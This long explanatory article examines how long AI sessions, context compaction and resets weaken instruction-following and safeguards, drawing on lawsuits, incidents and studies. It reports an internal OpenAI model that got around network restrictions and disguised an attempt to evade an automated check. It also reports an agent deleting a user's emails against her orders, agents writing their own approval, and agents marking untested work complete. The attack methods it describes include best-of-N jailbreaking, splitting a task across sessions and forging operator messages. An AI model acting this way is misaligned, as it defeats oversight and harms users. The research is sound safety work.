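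The copying that Gamage describes is a simple version of the same mechanism, but it concerns bullet points, so it is weak evidence about changes in character or goals.

### ChatGPT and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI gave the best-known warning about long conversations in August 2025, when it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The post, quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

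OpenAI published the post on August 26, 2025, the same day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide on April 11 of that year after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the parents allege that the model, GPT-4o, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him instructions and encouragement. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing of November 25, 2025, it stated that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he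 used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The two accounts could both be true. A chatbot could recommend help many times and still give dangerous answers later, which is the pattern OpenAI described in its August post. But that post is about ChatGPT in general and does not admit that this happened here. Showing that length weakened the safeguards would require establishing when the harmful replies came and whether the same messages would have produced them in a new conversation. The post also does not identify what caused the decline it describes. Dilution, drift and copying could each have caused it.

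The case is pending, and the allegations are unproven. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge joined it with 12 others for coordinated handling, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

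OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT to take better account of risk that builds up over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the changes.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Long runs also give agents more chances to act against their instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it also did things that OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't caught.

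The model often kept trying when it met a technical restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only in an internal channel, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public post. The model got around its network restrictions and posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when an automated check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing.

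OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. It reports that the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (a rollout is one run of the model).

However, poor memory can't explain all of these incidents. In the public post, the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. When it evaded the automated check, it wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it meant to evade the check. It hadn't forgotten the restriction, so better recall alone wouldn't have stopped it.

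OpenAI therefore also added a monitor that reads the whole run. Its older controls judged one action at a time, and in a long run each action can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. Fu and colleagues' fragments exploit the same weakness in text. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gave no detection rate or number of false alarms, and it acknowledged that the model might not attempt the same thing in a replay.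 A monitor that is itself a language model also has to read a very long text, which can make it less accurate.

### How far training can help

OpenAI's result is the most direct evidence that training can improve a model's recall of its instructions over a long run. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much recall improved or at what length it still fails. It also introduced the training, the monitor and new user controls together, which makes it hard to attribute the later good behavior to any one of them.

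Gemma 4 31B's near-perfect record in Gamage's tests shows that rules don't have to weaken at these lengths. Gamage could not tell whether the reason was Gemma's training, its mixture of local and global attention, or something the server does with the prompt.

Fu and colleagues tested whether safety training helps a small open model, with seven billion parameters, respond safely when a harmful aim is split into fragments. SafePATH training raised the model's share of safe answers from 34% to 82%, and STAR-1 training raised it to 55%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Its refusal rate for these rose from 1.6% to 41.2% after SafePATH and 36.4% after STAR-1. Some of the gain in safe answers may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind, which is a poor trade-off for a product that people use for ordinary work.

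Newer commercial models aren't consistently safer. With fragments in 64,000 tokens of text, the share of safe answers rose from 16% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 78% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 22% for version 2.5 of Google's Flash model to 6% for version 3. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than these and may do better or worse.

Training can make a model more likely to follow instructions in general, but it can't teach the model a rule that a user makes up later, or help the model follow that rule once a summary has left the rule out.

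## How summarizing the history deletes instructions

Compaction can remove a rule from the context completely, because it replaces older text with a summary that may describe the task in detail but leave out what the user had forbidden. A diluted rule is still in the context, and the model may still follow it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, who, according to Fortune (2026), directs "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant running on her Mac mini, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent acted without her approval.

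Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's February 23 post and described its screenshots, which show the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk, including one it had labeled "Nuclear option." Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and then wrote "Do not do that," "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW." The commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer. She shut down the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

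The screenshots show commands and messages but not the compaction, which is Yue's explanation. She wrote that the same approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this account to Yue. Without the summary, outsiders can't confirm that the instruction was missing from it. As another possible factor, Yue mentioned that before the incident she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

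Her explanation is plausible, and it shows why a small trial can mislead testers, who can't see what compaction will remove if the trial never fills the context window.

Yue sent her stop messages after the deletions had begun, so a lost instruction does not by itself explain why the agent ignored them. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, points to a separate cause. Before the change, a chat message halted a run only if the entire message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched. OpenClaw (2026) released an expanded list on February 25, and according to its *FAQ*, all three of her stop messages now work.

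OpenClaw treated Yue's orders as ordinary messages. Depending on a setting, the program can pass a new message to the model before the model's next decision or hold the message until the current run ends. If Yue's copy was set to hold messages, the model never saw her orders while it was deleting.

### Compaction step by step

Harnesses differ in the details, but the usual procedure has four steps:

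1. The harness counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction when ℓ(H) ≥ αL. Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the size of the window, and α is a fraction that the harness's developer chooses. With a window of one million tokens and α = 0.9, compaction starts at 900,000 tokens.
2. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a request for a summary at the end.
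3. The harness removes the history from the context and puts the summary in its place. It normally keeps the system message, and some harnesses also keep the latest few turns.
4. The model continues from the summary. At the next compaction, it summarizes a history that begins with the earlier summary.

If the summary in step 2 omits a rule, later summaries have nothing to restore it from. The loss is hard to notice because the rule stays visible on the user's screen.

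*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens, a 182-fold reduction on average. Those summaries also have to cover the goal, the work done so far and the next steps, so a one-sentence rule may be left out.

The wording of the summarization prompt also affects whether rules survive. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, but summaries written with it still lose rules. Salle and colleagues saw the same loss in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent whose prompt includes a request for constraints "that should persist."

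### Other ways to free up space

A harness doesn't have to rely on a summary alone. The main methods treat a rule in the user's first message differently:

| Method | What leaves the context | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only recent turns | All older text | Lost, unless someone repeated it recently |
| Summarize | The full history | Kept only if the summary includes it |
| Clear old tool results | Output from earlier tool calls | Kept |
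| Save the transcript and summarize | The full history, with a copy on disk | Still in the file, but the agent has to look for it |

Clearing tool results does the least damage to rules that users type. But it would remove rules the agent has read from a file, like the policy file in Gamage's experiment. Clearing also just delays the problem, because a long enough session will fill the window with other text. Salle and colleagues therefore combined it with summaries. Their version kept about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaced older results with a short placeholder.

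They also tested saving the whole transcript to a file before each summary and telling the agent where the file was, so it could look up anything the summary left out. This didn't improve scores on any of their three benchmarks, and on one it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that has lost a prohibition also has no particular reason to search an old transcript for it.

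A summarization method that works for one model may hurt another's performance on the task. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin of error. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and didn't affect Opus's.

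### An inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues simulated Yue's situation to test whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to." When the context reached 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions.

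The agent deleted no emails before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary.

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). In one session, the summary dropped the rule and also restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions.

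The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases such as "Keep going." The rule survived in five of the 20 summaries. This shows that the failure Yue described can happen, but with so few summaries, the true rate for this agent could be well above or below 30%.

### How often summaries keep a rule

The inbox experiment involved one rule and one model. Wang and colleagues created a broader test, ConPact, which inserts standing instructions into long histories and checks whether they survive compaction. It uses 15 instructions, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder" and a request to use metric units. Each instruction is inserted into 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens, with 50 each from chats, tool-using agents and research agents. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the instruction, and it agreed with a human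 on all 50 summaries that both checked.

On average, only 17% of the rules survived across eight compaction methods and three kinds of history. The 24 results ranged from 0% to 98%. The table shows six of the methods. GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories, of 220,000 tokens, and fewer trials.

| Compaction method | Tool-using agents | Research agents | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
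| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

A better model and a prompt with a place for constraints can therefore preserve nearly all the rules in some settings, but the same combination lost more than nine in ten in chats. This is partly because each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date. Real chats are usually more coherent, so the chat column probably overstates the problem.

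Rules that people wrote for real tasks also disappeared. Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with records of agents working on those issues. No method of shortening the history kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Even keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

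Several things affect a rule's chances:

- Length. With histories of 10,000 tokens from tool-using agents, retention reached about 90%. It fell as the histories grew, while the summaries stayed about the same size.
- Position. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of rules survived when they were in the first user message of a tool-using history, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. Halving the history raised the first figure to 59% and hardly changed the last.
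- Wording. With the same model and Anthropic's prompt, retention was 9.1% for a plain rule. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0%, and also adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 24.1%.
- Repetition. Stating a rule up to ten times helped considerably, but by about 30 repetitions further ones made little difference.

Rules at the beginning had no advantage in ConPact, although passages at the beginning did in Liu and colleagues' question-answering test. Wang and colleagues think that whether a summary keeps a rule depends on how far the rule is from the request for the summary, which comes last. This is bad for users, who tend to set rules at the start.

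Compacting earlier would keep each history short but require more compactions. If each compaction kept a rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which schedule is best over a whole session.

### Measuring the effect on behavior

A rule's presence in a summary matters only if it changes what the model does. To measure this, Wang and colleagues gave the model a request and two possible responses, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. A model can pick the right response by luck or habit, so they defined *effective retention* to correct for that:

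effective retention = (C − B) ÷ (U − B)

C is the compliance rate after compaction. B is the rate when nobody stated the rule, and U is the rate when the harness adds the rule back after the summary. A score of 1 means the rule kept its full effect, and 0 means it had no effect left.

For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt on tool-using histories, C was 58.5%, B was 46.1% and U was 98.3%:

(58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 ÷ 52.2 = 23.8%

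The model complied 58.5% of the time, but it would have chosen the compliant response 46.1% of the time without the rule, so less than a quarter of the rule's possible effect remained.

Even when the model received the entire history with the rule still in it, compliance was only 65.1%, which gives a score of 36%. Much of the shortfall on this test therefore comes from dilution rather than compaction.

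Compaction accounted for more of the lost compliance in a more realistic version, which used six of the rules and let the model write its own response or call a tool. Compliance was 27.8% without the rule, 73.4% with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% with the rule added back. By the same formula, about 63% of the rule's effect remained with the full history and under 6% remained after compaction.

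### When someone asks for the forbidden action

Chen (2026) tested this more directly in *Governance Decay*. Each episode begins with a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does a series of harmless tasks before someone asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's tool call broke the rule.

The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, covering seven models, nine rules and seven conditions. No model broke the rule when it was in the full context, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Each model's rate comes from only 27 episodes.

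With no rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time. One compaction therefore raised the rate of forbidden actions nearly two-thirds as much as leaving the rule out entirely.

Chen then found that agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. The summaries could have differed in other ways that affected the result, so Chen also edited one by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it and never when Chen put it back. It also never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. These results are good evidence that the deletion caused the violations, at least in short sessions where dilution is weak.

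The model that writes the summary can differ from the one that acts on it. Chen tried every pairing of three models, with 15 episodes each, and measured how often the agent broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

All three agents did well with GLM's summaries, and GLM did badly with the other models' summaries. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, determines the outcome. This slightly overstates the result, because Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Still, an operator who tests only the agent could miss the main source of risk.

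Compaction mostly led models to break rules that their training didn't already reinforce. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 points for actions like revealing a customer's Social Security number, which training discourages even if the summary omits the rule. A safety test limited to obviously harmful requests could therefore detect almost no problems in a harness that regularly loses its operator's rules.

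Chen also tested whether a policy's location mattered by putting the same policies in different parts of the context and compacting it. Violations didn't rise when the policy was in the system message, which the harness left intact. They rose by 50 points when it was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. A developer can therefore protect a policy by putting it in the system message, but most users can't edit that message, and their instructions go into the part the harness compacts.

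Chen's rates come from difficult conditions, in which every episode ended with a request to break the rule and the summaries had a tight word limit. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But most of the episodes had only one compaction, and in a separate test, violations reached 78% after four compactions.

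The problem also appeared in software that developers use to build agents. With DeepSeek as the agent, violations reached 65% with a summarizing step in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summarizer, and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops the oldest messages. Each figure comes from 20 runs. An attacker who controls text that the agent reads can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

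### Good scores with missing rules

The models in these experiments were mostly small or mid-sized, and the tasks were artificial. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported a test with larger models on tasks that take hours. They varied how often compaction happened by setting it to trigger at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times.

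Scores barely changed for these two models, which both have windows of about a million tokens. They changed more for GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window. On PaperBench, it scored 0.38 with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more.

Compaction affected the rules much more than the scores. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from scratch, and the first message sets three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or base its version on the original. After the first compaction, the summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

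Part of this increase may come from the mix of models, because the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76. Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51 and never dropped all three. Newer models are now available, and these results may not hold for them.

An agent can still score well on a benchmark after compaction deletes its rules, because its work is saved in files on disk. It can open its code and see what it has built and what still needs fixing. The rules were only in the conversation, so it can't recover them this way. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because most of what the summary loses is easy to recover. A developer who checks only whether the agent finished the job will probably conclude that compaction is harmless.

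Real conversations contain more instructions that are recorded nowhere else. In 44 sessions between people and a coding agent, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints still in force when compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do. A second model acting as judge found a higher overall loss of 24.5%.

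Summaries in the real sessions kept 81% of constraints, far more than ConPact's 17%, but the two studies used different models and harnesses and counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described the product, which a summary of the work would naturally mention. ConPact's main test put a rule at the start of an unrelated history. The higher figure is probably the better guide for ordinary coding sessions, but a user's instruction to leave something alone still has about a one-in-three chance of disappearing at the next compaction.

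### Whether lost rules lead to violations

A missing rule does no harm if the agent has no reason to break it. Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke rules more often after summaries dropped them.

The ProgramBench analysis covers each rule after each compaction, excluding runs in which the agent had already cheated. Before the next compaction, agents broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The analysis of real coding sessions covers only constraints that became relevant again. The agent violated 7 of 24 missing constraints (29%) and 26 of 137 that were still present (19%).

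In both settings, violations were more common when the rule was missing, but either difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). Salle and colleagues therefore don't claim that losing the rules caused the violations.

Compaction can't explain some of the cheating, because in ten of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, the first violation came before any compaction. The two GPT models usually broke a rule after a summary had dropped it, but their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so this timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

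This is consistent with Chen's results. Chen asked for the forbidden action right after compaction, so a missing rule mattered immediately. The agents in ProgramBench may have had little reason to use the internet at any given moment. The case of Yue's inbox was closer to Chen's experiment, because deleting emails was the obvious next step once the agent had lost the instruction to wait.

### Restating and pinning rules

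The simplest remedy is for the user to repeat the rule after compaction, though the user has to know that compaction has happened. In the inbox experiment, this reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Repeating a rule puts it back in the context, but the model may still disobey it, especially if the summary has already changed the goal.

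Asking for a better summary helps only somewhat. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summarizer to preserve every standing instruction, retention on the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. Users can check a summary for missing rules if the harness shows it to them, but some services encrypt it.

With *pinning*, the harness stores standing instructions separately and puts them back after every compaction, so they don't depend on the summary. In Chen's main experiment, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, so they weren't avoiding violations by refusing everything.

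Chen's harness protected a clearly stated rule, but in a real conversation, software first has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any standing instruction to a list. The list captured 90.3% of the rules in chats, 93.7% in tool-using histories and 95.1% in research histories. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. For a 100,000-token history, the extra reading took 13 seconds at most.

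The remaining errors matter because the method did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails, and caught only 82.7% of those in chats. It also reads only what the user types, so it would miss a policy that the agent finds in a file. Chen likewise limits pinning to rules that software can extract as text, so an expectation that the user never put into words can't go on the list. A practical version also has to remove rules that the user has withdrawn, or the agent will keep following them.

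Pinning can also fail when someone forges an instruction. When Chen added a fake operator message stating that it replaced the pinned rules, violations rose from zero to 17%. Labeling the pinned rules as operator instructions that the conversation couldn't override reduced violations only to 10%. If the operator's authority exists only as text in the context, a model can't reliably distinguish a real update from a fake one. Chen concludes that real updates need a separate channel that messages and documents can't imitate.

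### Permissions enforced in code

For some actions, the harness can enforce the rule itself. The delete tool in the inbox experiment had no approval step, so only the instruction prevented a deletion. If the harness had required the user to confirm each deletion, it would have blocked every unauthorized one in the 30 sessions, whatever the summary contained.

A check like this has to cover every way of performing the action. Yue's agent was running general terminal commands, so a confirmation step on a "delete email" button wouldn't have stopped it. An account that could read emails but not delete them would have been safer, though Yue would then have had to make the approved deletions herself or grant more access later.

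Stop commands also work best when the harness handles them outside the model. OpenClaw already did this, but its list of accepted words was too short for someone typing in a panic. With a visible stop button on the phone, users wouldn't have to guess the right phrase.

Code can block a payment above a set limit or a message to an outside address, but it can't easily tell whether an agent has relied on primary sources or left a design decision to the user. Pinning is the best-tested remedy for rules that code can't easily check, though the model can still ignore them. For irreversible deletions, payments and messages, a permission check is safer because it doesn't depend on the model remembering or obeying the rule.

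## What a session reset removes and what it hides

A plain session reset empties the context, whereas compaction shortens it. The reset removes whatever was harming the old session, such as false conclusions, failed attempts, drift, or text planted by an attacker. Because it doesn't separate useful text from harmful text, it also removes the user's corrections, earlier signs of danger, and any trace that someone has already made the same request twenty times.

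### Turn limits on Bing Chat

Microsoft used resets on a large scale in February 2023, while testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Within little more than a week, users reported that the bot could turn hostile in long conversations. In one exchange that Prakash (2023) recounts, a user asked several questions and then mentioned being a journalist, and the bot replied that it felt "betrayed and angry."

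Microsoft responded by limiting chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long chats could confuse the model, and that users had to clear the context at the end of each session "so the model won't get confused." They did this by clicking a broom icon. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, the bot sometimes mixed up the user's query, the search results and its own answers. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to 6 turns and then to 8.

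The limits had little effect on most users. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But an agent that works for hours couldn't operate under such limits. Microsoft's announcement gives no figures on how much the limits improved the bot's replies, so it is better evidence of what the company believed than of how well resets work.

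### Clearing the context and interrupting the user

Bing's session limit cleared the model's context, while its daily limit made the user stop. Break reminders, which some newer laws on companion chatbots require, affect only the user, not the model's context. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to remind users they know are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. These reminders must appear at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at the same interval that the user isn't talking to a human, but doesn't require one to take a break.

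A reminder to take a break doesn't change the context. If a teenager takes an hour off and returns to the same chat, the harness sends the model the same history, including whatever had gone wrong in it. A reset doesn't make the user stop, so someone in distress can clear the chat and keep typing.

### Second opinions from a fresh session

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how the chatbot spent the next three weeks convincing him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break modern encryption. Brooks repeatedly asked whether he was delusional, and it kept reassuring him. On May 24 he described the claims to Google's Gemini in a new chat, and Gemini put the odds that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." After Brooks passed messages between the two chatbots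 for half an hour, ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was fake.

A New York Times passage quoted by Longreads (2025) attributes Gemini's verdict to its fresh start, since it saw the whole fantastical story in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. In the same passage, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, says that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognize that what they are saying has become absurd.

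According to Milton's account, Brooks had already tried Gemini about a week earlier and received the reply that if his theory worked, his would be a mind "operating on a level almost unprecedented in human history." Gemini hadn't taken part in the ChatGPT conversation that time either. Brooks later realized that his first prompts had been leading, so on May 24 he used neutral wording and asked about a hypothetical case. The different answer he got that day may have come from the wording as much as from the missing history.

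A new ChatGPT conversation might not have settled the matter, because OpenAI had updated ChatGPT in April 2025 to draw on a user's earlier chats.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) sent the same 12 messages to five models with different amounts of chat history. The messages covered subjects such as stopping psychiatric medication and cutting off family. The history came from a 116-turn chat with GPT-5.0 Instant, in which one of the researchers played "Lee," a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. The models received none of that chat, its first 50 turns, or all of it (about 30,000 tokens).

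Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on risky behaviors, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on safe ones, such as suggesting outside help. They didn't know which model had written each reply. The averages below also include a few extra messages that the models received only with the full history.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Change as the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
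| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None that was statistically significant |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with partial history and 2.12 with full history, so a reset would have lowered its risk considerably. A reset would have helped much less with Grok, which scored 1.65 with no history. When a user with no previous messages proposed cutting off family to focus on "the mission," Grok recommended blocking their texts and changing phone numbers. Someone who starts a fresh chat to get a second opinion on a delusion could get a more harmful answer than the first.

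Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant used the conversation history as evidence, which a reset would have removed. A message that is ambiguous on its own can be alarming after a hundred turns of growing delusion, and with the longer history these models showed more concern and challenged the belief more often. They also often took responsibility for the earlier replies, so that the change of course wouldn't feel like a betrayal.

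The study covers one fictional user and mostly one reply per combination of model, message and history. The earlier replies also came from a different model than the ones Nicholls and colleagues tested. The direction of the effects is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

### Handoff notes

Developers also reset agents deliberately and give the next session notes from the last one. Anthropic compared this with compaction while building a harness for long coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it estimated that it was nearing the end of its context window, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety." Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Anthropic got better results by clearing the context and starting a new agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. But the resets made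 the harness more complicated, slowed each run and used more tokens.

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this habit, so Anthropic removed the resets and went back to one continuous session with compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the leftover resets as "dead weight." A developer who copies a harness designed for an older model may keep resets that no longer help, and lose information at each one.

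Handoff notes are also easier to inspect than compaction summaries. One developer (slhck.info, 2026) relied heavily on compaction at first, but couldn't easily see afterward what the summary had kept or dropped, or which assumptions had survived. A person can read a handoff note before the next session starts and add a missing rule. But the note is still a summary, usually written by a model, so it can leave out a prohibition just as a compaction summary can. Anthropic's comparison concerned how well the agents worked, so it doesn't show whether handoff notes preserve rules better.

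A new session can also misread the work it inherits. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of earlier work at Anthropic, lists several failures. Some agents ran out of context partway through a feature and left broken, undocumented code for the next session. Others saw that a lot of work had been done and wrongly declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end, and the next session had no memory that this testing had been skipped.

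Anthropic's remedy was to have one agent break the project into a task list and later agents complete one feature at a time. A newer Anthropic system also keeps a permanent log of each session outside the context window. The agent can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, so clearing the context no longer destroys the record.

### Repeated attempts and divided tasks

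A stateless model judges a request only by the text it receives with that request. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one in 100 variations of a harmful request. If someone tries N variations in separate sessions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a model's refusal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A person who had refused the same request 99 times would be suspicious of the hundredth, but the model processes each attempt as if it were the first. Researchers call this method *best-of-N jailbreaking*, and Anthropic cites it as an attack that becomes visible only across multiple requests.

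An attacker can also divide one harmful task among several sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation. In another, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest a cyberattack. Fu and colleagues' scattered fragments reached the model in a single prompt, so a better model could have recognized the aim. When the task is split across sessions, no single context contains the whole plan, and more careful reasoning within one session can't supply the missing parts.

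Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software split the operation into technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. The software tracked the whole operation and combined the results from different sessions. Claude also wrote progress files that let the attackers resume after interruptions, as handoff notes do for ordinary developers.

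The attackers therefore had a continuous record of the campaign, while each instance of Claude saw only part of it. Besides splitting the work, they deceived Claude by posing as employees of security companies doing defensive tests. Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to how sustained the activity was, a pattern that is much easier to see across many sessions than within one.

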